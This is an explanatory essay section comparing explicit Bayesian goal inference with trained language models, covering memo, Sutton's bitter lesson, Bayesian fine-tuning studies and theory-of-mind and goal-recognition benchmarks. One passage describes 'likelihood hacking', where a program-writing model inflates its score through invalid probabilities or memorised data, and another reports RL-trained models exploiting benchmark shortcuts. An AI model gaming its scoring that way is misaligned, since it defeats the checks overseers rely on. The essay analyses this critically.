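A restricted language prevents an error by making it impossible to write. Chandra and colleagues give the example of Stan, in which a programmer can't misapply Bayes' rule by forgetting that one quantity depends on another, because the programmer states the model and Stan carries out the inference. A programmer who writes the inference by hand in a general-purpose language can leave out a term and still get a plausible number.

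memo adds protection against mistakes about minds. It has one word for choosing and others for knowing and thinking, so a programmer has to state whether Zoe picks a bar or is merely unsure which bar Ali picked. That makes the mistake in the WebPPL program much harder to commit by accident.

However, no language can prevent false statements about a particular person. A programmer can write that Kofi knows about the tomato paste whether or not he does. A restricted language also can't supply a missing goal, correct a wrong cost or reveal a habit nobody mentioned. Only evidence about the world can expose these mistakes.

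That evidence could come from the person's behaviour. A system could choose the model that gives the highest probability to what the person did, whereas AutoToM chooses the most confident one. This would meet the objection about confidence, since it would favour models that explain the evidence. But a language model that writes the program may also raise that probability without explaining anything. Research from 2026 calls this likelihood hacking.

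A small example shows how it can happen. Over ten evenings, someone has tea seven times and soup three times. Three programs try to explain this:

- One gives tea and soup a probability of 0.5 each, and scores 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.
- One gives tea 0.7 and soup 0.3, and scores 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ ≈ 0.002.
- One gives tea a "probability" of 1 and soup a "probability" of 1 as well, and scores 1.

The last program has the highest score by a factor of about 450, but it captures nothing about the person. Its numbers add up to 2, so they aren't probabilities. A program that leaves out the ten observations can get the same score, because it has no data to fit. A system that generates many programs and keeps the highest scorers, or trains the language model to produce more like them, will favour any program that exploits a loophole, even if nobody intended it to.

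A restricted language can rule out this error. It can require the probabilities of all possible outcomes to add up to 1, so the program that gives both drinks a probability of 1 wouldn't run. It can also feed in the observations itself, so that a program can't skip them or count them twice.

A program that has memorised the ten evenings would still run. It could assign probability 1 to the exact sequence that occurred and 0 to every other, which obeys all the rules and scores 1. To detect the memorisation, the system has to test the program on an eleventh evening.

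## The case for a trained network with no explicit inference

Planners, Bayesian networks and languages such as memo all depend on a theory of how people act that somebody has written down. Sceptics think nobody should write such a theory, because a network with enough data and computing power will learn a better one.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for this view is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looks back on 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that take advantage of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". In fields such as speech recognition, he writes, researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into their systems, which helped at first and was satisfying to do. Progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from people who instead scaled up search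 and learning.

Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation falls exponentially, yet most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better.

The essay also argues that the contents of minds are too complex for simple theories, so researchers should build in only general methods for discovering that complexity. This argument extends easily to models of human goals. The assumptions in CLIPS about joint plans, occasional remarks and random mistakes work in a puzzle about keys, but people laying a table also follow habits, get distracted and put out the good plates to impress a guest. A designer could keep adding terms for such things and never finish. A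 network trained on enough human behaviour might learn all of these without anyone naming them. If Sutton's pattern holds, hybrid systems will do well on small tests, level off and then fall behind.

### Whether language models are an example

Sutton himself has doubts about ever larger language models, though people often cite the essay in favour of them. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he agreed that language models use massive computation, but said that they also absorb a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written, and that their supply of data is limited to what is on the internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

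Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for a system that then learns from experience. Sutton replied that researchers could have started with human knowledge in every earlier case too, but that in practice this always turned out badly. He speculated that the reason is that people get locked into the approach they began with.

On this view, the lesson applies to a bigger language model as much as to a hybrid system, because both rely on human knowledge, whether a programmer wrote it down or a network absorbed it from text. Sutton also thinks the world is too big to teach an assistant everything in advance, so the assistant has to learn about the particular people it works with and "what they like, as opposed to what average people like". Goal inference addresses this problem, since a posterior adapts to one person, but it adapts only within the hypothesis space, and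 Sutton wants experience to change the network itself.

He told Patel that the lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and might not hold for the next 70 years.

### Search is a general method too

Defenders of hybrid systems can reply that planners are search algorithms, and Sutton names search alongside learning as a method that keeps improving with more computation. With a faster computer, CLIPS could evaluate longer plans, and sequential Monte Carlo could keep more hypotheses and come closer to the exact posterior. Defenders can also point out that Bayes' rule contains no domain knowledge, such as facts about kitchens, that might become outdated.

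Sutton's favourite examples combine search with learning. He praises AlphaZero, which mastered chess and other board games, because it learned from its own games rather than human ones. But AlphaZero also searches ahead before each move, using rules that its programmers supplied. Its successor, MuZero, learned its own model for this search. Sutton's outline of an intelligent agent also includes a model that predicts the results of the agent's actions. He has no objection to an explicit model as long as the agent learns it from experience.

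The dispute is therefore about how much designers build in. CLIPS has a lot built in, including the rules of its world, the possible goals and the actions worth mentioning. In later systems, a language model proposes the goals or writes the rules, so designers may need to build in little more than the assumption that people act on their beliefs to achieve their goals. A network trained on human behaviour would very likely learn the same assumption, so building it in shouldn't limit a system much.

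Before a program can use the assumption that people act rationally, somebody has to specify how people fall short of it. The Boltzmann rule covers random mistakes but not habits. Suppose someone habitually opens the left-hand cupboard while thinking, regardless of what they want. Bowls are kept there, so the model gives this action a probability of 0.8 if they want bowls and 0.2 if they want forks. After they open it three times, the odds in favour of bowls are 4³ = 64 to 1, which raises the probability that they want bowls from a prior of 0.5 to 0.98. It should still be 0.5, because the action is equally likely under both goals.

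More computation doesn't help here, since it only brings the system closer to 0.98. Search can reduce the error from approximating a posterior, but not the error from a wrong likelihood. A network trained on this person's behaviour could learn that the cupboard isn't evidence about their goal.

A hybrid system could learn this too, if its language model wrote a model of the person that included the habit and the system tested that model on new behaviour. Sutton's remaining objection would be that a person or language model may not think to write down the right habits.

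### Learning to update beliefs by predicting text

A network might also learn to do Bayesian inference without being instructed to. Training adjusts a language model to give a high probability to whatever comes next in its training text. If many different people wrote that text, predicting it well requires inferring what kind of person wrote each piece.

Suppose the training data are diaries of breakfast drinks. Half the diarists have tea on 90% of mornings and the other half on 10%, but no diary states which kind its writer is. The best prediction for the first morning is 0.5. After one morning of tea, the writer is a tea lover with probability 0.9, so the best prediction for the next morning is:

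P(tea) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

After two mornings of tea, the probability of tea on the next morning is 0.89. A network that predicts these diaries as well as possible has to output 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89, which are the numbers Bayes' rule gives, even though nobody specified that there are two kinds of diarist.

*Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, gives the general form. If z is the hidden cause of the text, such as the kind of diarist, the ideal prediction is:

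P(next word | text so far) = sum of P(next word | z) × P(z | text so far) over every z

The last factor is a posterior. The network never has to compute it explicitly, but its predictions have to reflect it. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains why training should push a network toward such predictions. By definition, a Bayesian predictor has the lowest average error over the tasks in its training mixture, so it also adapts fastest to a new task from that mixture. The network may reach these predictions by a procedure that looks nothing like Bayes' rule, such as a form of gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections used to train networks.

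This is a strong argument about an ideal network, and it provides tests for real ones. In the diary example, tea followed by coffee should lead to the same prediction as coffee followed by tea, because the order carries no information. Today's prediction should also equal the average of tomorrow's possible predictions. After one morning of tea, the predicted probability of tea is 0.82. The next morning, it will rise to 0.89 with probability 0.82 or fall to 0.5 with probability 0.18, which averages 0.82. Statisticians call this the martingale property. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, high-capacity networks come close to the ideal predictor in experiments, but real language models only partly pass these tests. For instance, their predictions change with the order of the examples in the prompt.

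The contradictions that led Choudhury and colleagues to check every hypothesis against earlier answers are a similar failure. Training can help, though. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) studied small models trained on artificial text. The models' degrees of belief were inconsistent at first but gradually became coherent with further training on text the models had generated themselves.

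The argument also supports good inference only for the mixture that the network trained on. Internet text probably contains few long records of one person choosing between similar options, so a language model may not learn a new user's taste efficiently.

### Training on a Bayesian model's guesses

A middle position is to train the network with an explicit model and then drop the model. Qiu, Sha and colleagues tried this with an assistant that recommends flights in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They adapted the task from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), in which users described in words the flight they wanted. In the new version, the assistant has to learn users' preferences from their choices alone.

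In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which flight the user chose. A simulated user can have a strong or weak preference for high or low values of each feature, or no preference. Five settings for each of four features give 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 possible users after excluding the one with no preferences at all. After every round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights.

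With only 624 possible users, a program called the Bayesian Assistant can apply Bayes' rule exactly, starting with equal probabilities for each user. It predicted the chosen flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, where guessing would score 33%. Most language models hardly improved. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, and GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%. The best language model, Llama 3 70B, rose from 45% to 58%, while people who played the assistant went from 39% to 47%. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the conversation to 30 rounds made a meaningful difference.

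Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models, meaning that they trained them further on examples of the task. One version learned from an assistant that always recommended the right flight. The other learned from the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong in early rounds. These are the percentages of correct recommendations for Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
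|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, after one round | 37 | 50 | 57 |
| Flights, after five rounds | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Hotels, final round | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Web shopping, final round | 54 | 61 | 73 |

The network probably learns faster from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses than from the correct answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong, because the guesses contain less noise. Suppose that after one round the evidence gives Flight 2 a probability of 0.5 and the other two flights 0.25 each. The Bayesian Assistant recommends Flight 2 every time, which is the best conclusion from the evidence. The correct answer is Flight 2 in only half of such cases, and in the rest the network learns from an answer it had no way to predict. With unlimited examples, the network should learn the same thing from the correct answers, by the reasoning in the diary example.

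The models trained on flights saw no hotels or shopping during training. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, so success there is less surprising. Web shopping uses real product descriptions and a range of preferences too large to list, so nobody could easily build a Bayesian Assistant for it. Training on flights still helped all three models in shopping, although training directly on shopping helped more. Training on Bayesian guesses also still worked better than training on correct answers, but for Qwen 2.5 7B the difference in shopping was only 69% to 66%.

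This is the best evidence for the middle position, because the network went on working where its teacher couldn't. It also counts somewhat against Sutton, who told Patel that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well. (He might answer that the researchers did the important part by choosing what to teach.)

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to choose flights. The untrained models predicted their choices well from the start but didn't improve from round to round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that such models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option, which is a decent guess about real travellers. The models trained on Bayesian guesses improved and predicted people's choices better than the Bayesian Assistant did.

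That last comparison is weak evidence about explicit inference in general. The Bayesian Assistant treats all preferences as equally common and checks whether each set of preferences is compatible with the user's choice. If a person who prefers short flights picks a long one by mistake even once, their true preferences are ruled out. A Boltzmann likelihood, which allows for mistakes, and a prior that favours cheap flights would make the comparison much fairer.

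### What the training changes inside the network

A network could imitate the Bayesian Assistant without representing any beliefs about the user. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looked for such beliefs inside the models from the flight study, mainly Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version on this task, although language models are often sensitive to order.

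The researchers fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate the user's preferences from the network's internal activity. The probes worked from the middle layers onwards, and their estimates matched the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs more closely in the version of the network trained on the Assistant's guesses.

But a network may contain information that it doesn't use, so Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the beliefs directly. They averaged the network's internal activity over 500 examples in which the evidence pointed to one preference, such as low prices, and mixed this average into its activity during other conversations. If the network's recommendations depend on its beliefs, the recommendations should change only when the Bayesian Assistant's would. The version trained on Bayesian guesses responded correctly 77% of the time, with equal weight given to cases that called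 for a change and cases that didn't. The version trained on correct answers scored 52%, close to chance. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

Next, they turned each network into a hybrid system by reading its beliefs with the probes and having a program calculate the best flight from them. This raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant from 84% to 86% for the network trained on Bayesian guesses, and from 69% to 78% for the other. Calculating the choice explicitly therefore adds little after Bayesian training, because the remaining errors are mainly in the beliefs. To do much better, a hybrid system would also have to update the beliefs outside the network.

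Qiu and colleagues had found more benefit from a similar step. They asked the models to rate the user's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5 and calculated recommendations from the ratings, which generally worked better than asking the models for a recommendation directly. They accept that hybrid systems can do better on simple tasks like this one, but they argue for dropping the explicit inference because it applies only to problems whose structure someone can specify.

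### Training on posteriors from probabilistic programs

The flight study needed a hand-written Bayesian model for its one training task. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* by having a language model write a new probabilistic program for each training example. They build on Wong and colleagues' on-demand synthesis, but use it to produce training data instead of running it for every question.

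A language model makes up a scenario with several questions, identifies the hidden quantities and writes a program in Pyro, a probabilistic programming language based on Python. One scenario might describe some sports matches and ask how strong a player is. The program calculates a posterior over answers from 0 to 100, and a smaller model learns to reproduce the whole distribution. If the program gives the answer k a probability p(k) and the smaller model gives it q(k), training minimises:

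loss = −[sum of p(k) × log q(k) over every answer k]

The loss is lowest when the model's distribution is identical to the program's. A model that puts all its probability on 60 has a high loss if the program spreads its probability between 40 and 80, even though 60 is the right average.

The dataset contains 14,912 scenarios and 59,633 questions about sport, healthcare and general situations. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, and held back whole patterns of evidence for testing, such as a player who usually wins but loses one match. Training reduced the error on the held-back patterns, and training only on sport also reduced the error on healthcare questions. On the outside benchmarks, learning the full distribution worked better than learning only its average.

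The trained Llama model also came closer to human judgments on the sports questions. The R² between its answers and people's, a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.509 to 0.775. The programs from Wong and colleagues' system reached 0.769, so the network matched people's judgments about as well as explicit inference did, without running a program.

Zhang and colleagues also report that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, did worse than even the untrained Llama model on the new scenarios. This result should be read with some caution, because the correct answer is whatever the program computed. If the language model that wrote the program misunderstood the scenario, a model that understood it properly would lose marks. The programs did agree closely with those of Wong and colleagues on matching scenarios. The comparison with people provides an independent check, but only for the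 sport scenarios.

The method does less for inferring preferences. When the researchers tested their trained models on the flight task, Llama's accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.3%. They report a much bigger improvement in the average penalty, −log of the probability given to the correct flight, which fell from 2.91 to 1.25. This was mostly because the model became less confident in its bad guesses. But giving each of the three flights a probability of 1/3 yields a penalty of log 3 = 1.10, so the trained model still did worse than an even spread.

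That is useful because an assistant does less harm if it can detect its own uncertainty. But the result is still far below the 75% that Qiu and colleagues reached by training a Llama model of the same size on flights. Most of the questions in the new dataset are about lasting traits, single events and comparisons between groups, so the training may have been too different from the task. General training on posteriors doesn't yet seem to replace training on inferring what people want.

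### High scores without much reasoning

Another way to drop explicit inference is to reward a network for correct answers and let it find its own method. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, used reinforcement learning to train five versions of Qwen 2.5 on 3,200 questions about who believes what. The models earned points for a correct answer and for putting their reasoning and answer in the required format, but not for the quality of the reasoning.

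These are the percentages of correct answers on Hi-ToM, the benchmark about chains of beliefs, alongside those for models that trained directly on the correct answers without writing out any reasoning:

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Direct training on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 30.3 | 70.8 | 81.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 79.2 | 80.5 |
| 3 billion | 39.2 | 81.2 | 87.0 |
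| 7 billion | 52.2 | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| 7 billion, long-context version | 40.7 | 84.5 | 86.5 |

GPT-4o, a far larger model, scored 69.0%. But as the smaller models reached their high scores, their responses got shorter. Those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank by 88.4%, and both it and the smallest model often just repeated the answer or copied the prompt's wording. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". The larger models' responses stayed long, and those of the long-context version tracked who had seen what.

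To check whether the written reasoning contained anything useful, the researchers removed its final conclusion, so that the answer couldn't be copied, and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini answered 30.5% of the hardest questions correctly on its own, 77.3% with reasoning from the long-context model, and 55.8% with reasoning from the 3-billion-parameter model. The two models' own scores on these questions were much closer, at 94.5% and 88.2%, so accuracy was a poor guide to how much sense the reasoning made.

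Lu and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks contain patterns a model can exploit. Scripts generate the Hi-ToM stories from templates. In ExploreToM, another of the test sets, the correct answer is "yes" for 22% of the questions and "no" for only 4%. The trained models did well on test sets with different stories and on longer chains of beliefs than they had trained on, but perhaps only because the same shortcuts work there. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports the less favourable result in its title for small models trained by reinforcement learning.

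These results make the benchmarks weaker evidence for either side. AutoToM, which uses an elaborate model of beliefs, scored 72.5% on a sample of Hi-ToM questions, while a network with half a billion parameters scored 81.0% on the full set after training on similar stories. AutoToM had no such training. A high score can therefore come from familiarity with the format, and the small network's higher score doesn't show that it understands people better.

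Short answers don't prove that a network ignores beliefs, either. The flight models write no reasoning, yet Tsvilodub and colleagues found beliefs inside one of them that affected its recommendations. Lu and colleagues suggest counterfactual questions as a better test. A tester could change a single fact in a story, such as whether a character was in the room when an object moved, and check whether the network changes its answer only when that character's belief would change.

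## Whether explicit inference makes goal inference more robust

The training experiments show that a network without explicit inference can do well on tasks close to those it trained on. Defenders of hybrid systems expect theirs to do better when conditions change, and they usually call this advantage robustness. The word covers several properties, and a system can have one without the others:

- Its answers stay the same when someone rewords or reorders the problem without changing the content.
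- Its answers improve as it sees more of what the person does.
- It copes with people who make mistakes, follow habits or want something unexpected.

Explicit inference helps almost by design with handling reworded input and accumulating evidence, as long as the language model gives it the right inputs. The case for it is much weaker when people are unpredictable, because an exact calculation from a wrong model of the person can produce near-certainty about the wrong goal.

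### Rewording the problem

A program that applies Bayes' rule gets the same posterior whatever order the goals are listed in, and a planner finds the same route whether its files call an object "key" or "teapot". Changes like these can disrupt a language model's answers, though less so when it reasons before answering.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tests models on altered versions of well-known theory-of-mind stories. The changes are of the kinds that once made GPT-3 fail, but the stories are new, so the models could not have seen them in training. Anthropic's Claude allows the cleanest comparison because users can switch its reasoning off. It answered the standard false-belief questions perfectly with or without reasoning. On the fourteen altered questions, it averaged 0.71 out of 1 with reasoning and 0.50 without.

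In one altered story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer, pointing out that Jake had packed the box himself. De Haan and colleagues take such cases as evidence that reasoning helps a model find an answer it could already reach, rather than giving it a new kind of social understanding.

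Nearly every model failed on two kinds of altered story, with or without reasoning. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu will look on the chest. But Adu would presumably see at once that the flower was gone, since it had been in plain view.

A hybrid system would get this right if its model of Adu included what he can see when he comes back. But the language model would have to write that into the model, and it might overlook it just as it did when answering the question. Explicit inference can't use a fact the language model has left out. AutoToM had a similar problem with the florist when it dropped the phrase "unbeknownst to her".

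### Consistent answers about the same belief

A robust system should also give consistent answers to different questions about the same thing. The 2023 benchmark FANToM tests this with small talk between several people. Someone leaves, the others discuss something new, and the person comes back. The model then answers several kinds of question, such as what that person believes, who could answer a particular question, and who has access to a piece of information. Under the strictest scoring, the model passes a conversation only if it answers every question about those beliefs correctly.

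In 2023, GPT-4 had the best strict score of any model tested, 12.3 out of 100, while graduate students scored 87.5. The Allen Institute for AI's account of the original results, *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?*, reports that neither step-by-step reasoning nor simple fine-tuning closed the gap. Fine-tuning improved a model's scores on individual types of question but did not make its answers coherent.

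Newer models score much higher. In an informal rerun in June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60. They did best on questions that offered two possible beliefs and worse when they had to list everyone who knew a particular piece of information. People did about equally well on every type of question.

The rise from 12.3 to 67.4 is too large to be explained by differences in method alone, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The rerun used a sample of 174 of the 870 question sets, and a language model graded the answers, whereas the original used simpler automatic rules. At least one of the official answers is also doubtful. In that conversation, Collin greets Nina as "Elena", the name of someone who had heard about his family's New Year tradition earlier. The benchmark's answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't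 know about the tradition, but if he has mistaken her for Elena, he would think she does.

Strict scoring also magnifies small error rates. A model that answers each of five questions correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. So a model can score in the sixties and still answer each question fairly well.

A program that stores one belief for each person and answers every question from those beliefs can't contradict itself in this way. But if it records the wrong person as absent, it will get all of the questions wrong.

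### Landmarks against language models

The best recent evidence on whether language models make use of additional observations comes from a study of goal recognition, the planning community's name for inferring goals from actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tests four language models and a symbolic method on the same problems, written in PDDL. Each problem includes the rules of the domain, the starting state, a list of possible goals and some of the actions an agent had taken. This comparison is fairer than the one between CLIPS and GPT-4V, in which only CLIPS had an exact map.

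The symbolic method uses landmarks. A landmark is an action that every plan for a goal has to include. Anyone who wants bowls on the table has to pick up the bowls, whichever way they walk around the kitchen. The method finds the landmarks of each goal in advance and scores the goal by the share of them that it has observed:

score(goal) = number of the goal's landmarks observed / total number of the goal's landmarks

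It returns the goal with the highest score, or several goals if they tie.

Suppose the goal of setting out plates and cutlery has four landmarks: open the cupboard, take the plates, open the drawer, take the cutlery. A second goal, which also includes bowls, has two more: take the bowls and take the soup spoons. After a person opens the cupboard and takes the plates, the first goal scores 2/4 = 0.5 and the second scores 2/6 = 0.33. If the person then takes the bowls, the second goal rises to 3/6 = 0.5 and the two goals tie.

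That tie is odd, because someone who wanted only plates and cutlery would have no reason to take the bowls. Under inverse planning, taking them would be strong evidence against that goal, but the landmark score has no penalty for unnecessary actions. The method is therefore explicit and symbolic but not Bayesian, and its results are only indirect evidence about systems such as CLIPS.

Gusmão and colleagues used four domains:

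- *Blocks World*, in which an agent stacks lettered blocks, with about 20 possible goals.
- *Campus*, a simple domain with short plans and only two possible goals.
- *Driverlog*, in which drivers and trucks deliver packages, with about seven possible goals.
- *Dock-Worker Robots*, also with about seven possible goals, but with plans that average 52 actions.

The recogniser received 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the actions in each plan, with 429 problems at each of the four lower levels and 163 at 100%. The visible actions were sampled at random from the whole plan and kept in order, so even the 10% level could include a late, revealing step.

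An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among the goals returned, which rewards a method for returning many. In Campus at the 10% level, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 100%, but it returned an average of 1.9 goals out of two. Precision corrects for this by dividing the credit for a right answer by the number of goals returned, which gives the chance that a goal picked at random from those returned is the true one. Picking at random from all the possible goals would give a precision of roughly 10% across the four domains.

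| Actions visible | Method | Accuracy (%) | Goals returned | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Landmarks | 44.8 | 1.3 | 39.4 |
| 10% | GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 4.9 | 27.6 |
| 10% | GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 4.6 | 14.9 |
| 10% | GPT-4o | 44.3 | 4.1 | 16.4 |
| 50% | Landmarks | 69.0 | 1.1 | 63.7 |
| 50% | GPT-OSS-20B | 76.7 | 2.7 | 54.3 |
| 50% | GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 1.7 | 32.1 |
| 50% | GPT-4o | 36.4 | 2.0 | 22.6 |
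| 100% | Landmarks | 98.8 | 1.2 | 89.1 |
| 100% | GPT-OSS-20B | 96.9 | 1.3 | 94.2 |
| 100% | GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 1.3 | 66.3 |
| 100% | GPT-4o | 44.8 | 1.8 | 32.1 |

The fourth language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, often returned nothing at all and reached only 24.5% accuracy with every action visible.

When few actions are visible, GPT-OSS-20B scores much higher than landmarks on accuracy but clearly lower on precision. Precision matters more if an assistant has to commit to a single goal, so landmarks would serve it better. An assistant that chooses help suited to several goals might do better with GPT-OSS-20B's longer list, because the true goal is more often on it.

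GPT-4o barely improved with more evidence. Its accuracy was the same whether it was given all of the actions or a tenth of them, and its precision rose only because it returned fewer goals. Its explanations often didn't match its scores. In one problem, it wrote that none of the goals included a certain block when several did. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on prior knowledge of such domains and failed to combine the observations.

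### Why a small model beat a larger one

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, did much better at every level than GPT-5.4, which was OpenAI's most capable model at the time of the experiments. This is probably because GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. It wrote about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,200, and a good part of those must have been the list of scores that the prompt required.

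The prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation. A model that reasons at length before answering loses little from this order, but a model that doesn't must guess the scores and then justify them. Gusmão and colleagues chose this order to stop the explanation from influencing the scores, and they name the reverse order as a next step. Their results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 therefore show how well these models do when they answer more or less immediately.

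The prompt didn't mention that actions could be missing, either. Some sequences looked impossible as a result, such as picking up one block and then another without putting the first one down. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes ignored the gaps, but in one problem it rated every goal equally likely instead. Qwen refused to answer some problems for the same reason. A sentence in the prompt saying that actions could be missing might have prevented this.

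At the 100% level, the agent has finished, so a recogniser can work out the final arrangement of the blocks and check which goal describes it. GPT-OSS-20B did roughly this in most problems, matching the facts produced by the actions against each goal. This level therefore tests careful tracking of the blocks more than inference under uncertainty, and GPT-5.4 sometimes failed by getting the final stack wrong. It is also too late for an assistant to help. At the 50% level, where help would still be useful, the landmark method had the best precision.

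The language models were also sensitive to the order in which the goals were listed. They gave less weight to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour the first, whereas the landmark method has no such bias.

In Gusmão and colleagues' study, Landmarks improved steadily with more evidence, as an explicit inference method should. GPT-OSS-20B also improved, so a model that reasons at length can make use of more evidence without explicit inference, at least in familiar domains. Earlier work on planning found that language models did far worse when researchers replaced the names of objects and actions with meaningless ones. Gusmão and colleagues didn't try this, so their results don't show whether GPT-OSS-20B would still improve with evidence in a domain it didn't recognise.

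They also didn't test a hybrid system. Every visible action was accurate, the true goal was always on the list, and the PDDL description was perfect, which removes most of the ways explicit inference goes wrong. Newer models have since replaced all four language models.

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) studies the same issue with a benchmark called BeliefTrack, in which a program can check a model's beliefs after every turn. The tasks are to discover a hidden rule and find the fault in a circuit. Ordinary language models often failed to revise a belief when the evidence required it, to keep one when it didn't, or to ignore irrelevant material. Prompting them to track their beliefs explicitly helped only a little. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct beliefs cut the failures by 70.9% on average.

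Prompting a language model to state its beliefs is not a substitute for a program that updates them, because a model that writes "my current belief is" before each answer can still update the belief wrongly. The success of training also supports the middle position of Qiu and colleagues.

### When the true goal is missing

Explicit inference can be confidently wrong when nobody has listed the person's goal. Suppose a helper thinks that someone in the kitchen wants either tea or soup, with equal probability. In fact the person is descaling the kettle. They fill it, switch it on and so on, and each of their first five actions has probability 0.6 if they want tea and 0.3 if they want soup. The posterior for tea is:

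0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.0778 / (0.0778 + 0.0024) = 0.97

The conclusion is wrong even though the arithmetic is right. Bayes' rule only compares the goals on the list with each other. Tea explains the actions badly, but the other goals explain them even worse, so each action doubles the odds in favour of tea.

If the list had included descaling, with the same prior as the others and a probability of 0.9 for each action, its posterior would have been 0.88. This is why it helps to have a language model propose goals, but any proposer will miss some, so a system also needs a way to detect when a goal is missing.

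One remedy is to add a hypothesis that means "none of these". The simplest likelihood for it assumes that the person picks among the available actions at random. Suppose there are always four actions, so that each has probability 0.25 under this hypothesis. Suppose also that the prior is 0.1 for "none of these" and 0.45 for each of the two drinks.

The new hypothesis, "none of these", works well if the person now does five strange things, such as pouring vinegar into the kettle, each with a probability of only 0.1 if the goal is tea and 0.05 if it is soup. "None of these" then gets 0.95, and the helper can stop and ask. Without that hypothesis, tea would again get 0.97, since the ratio between tea and soup is the same.

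The remedy fails in the original example. The person's actions looked fairly sensible for someone making tea, so the tea goal explains them much better than chance does, and "none of these" ends up with a probability of 0.003. The remedy detects a missing goal if that goal makes people act strangely, but not if it makes them act much like someone with a listed goal.

### Low β as a warning sign

A related remedy from robotics uses β, the reliability parameter in the Boltzmann rule. At β = 0 every goal predicts the same random behaviour, so inferring a very low β for every goal amounts to concluding that none of them explains the person's behaviour.

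Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had a robot arm infer both what a person cares about and how well that explains their behaviour. The arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table. It considers three things that might matter to the person: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. They compared three demonstrations:

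- In a simulated demonstration that kept the cup as close to the table as possible, the robot identified the right preference with a high β.
- When a real person demonstrated the same preference less smoothly, the robot still identified it, with a lower β and less certainty.
- In a simulated demonstration that kept the cup away from the person's body, which wasn't on the robot's list, the posterior spread out over all the preferences at the lowest values of β.

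The last demonstration was perfect for its purpose. It appeared random under the robot's model only because that model did not include distance from the person.

Bobu and colleagues suggest several uses for this warning. A robot that shares a task with a person could stop and ask what they want. One that receives a correction it can't explain could ignore it and carry on. It could also average over β, so that inputs it explains badly have less influence. Asking seems much the safest. A person who pushes the arm away from their body has a good reason, and a robot that ignores the push because it can't explain it would keep doing what the person objected to.

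In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), the robot also learns new intentions. If β falls below a threshold for every intention it knows, the robot concludes that the person's intention is missing, learns it and adds it to the list.

Bobu and colleagues accept that a robot can mistake a missing goal for slight noise, as the helper did with the kettle. They add that this becomes more likely as the list of possible goals grows richer, because some listed goal will then fit almost any single action fairly well. Only varied evidence over a longer time can show that no one goal fits everything. So when a language model proposes dozens of goals, the true one is less likely to be missing, but its absence is harder to notice.

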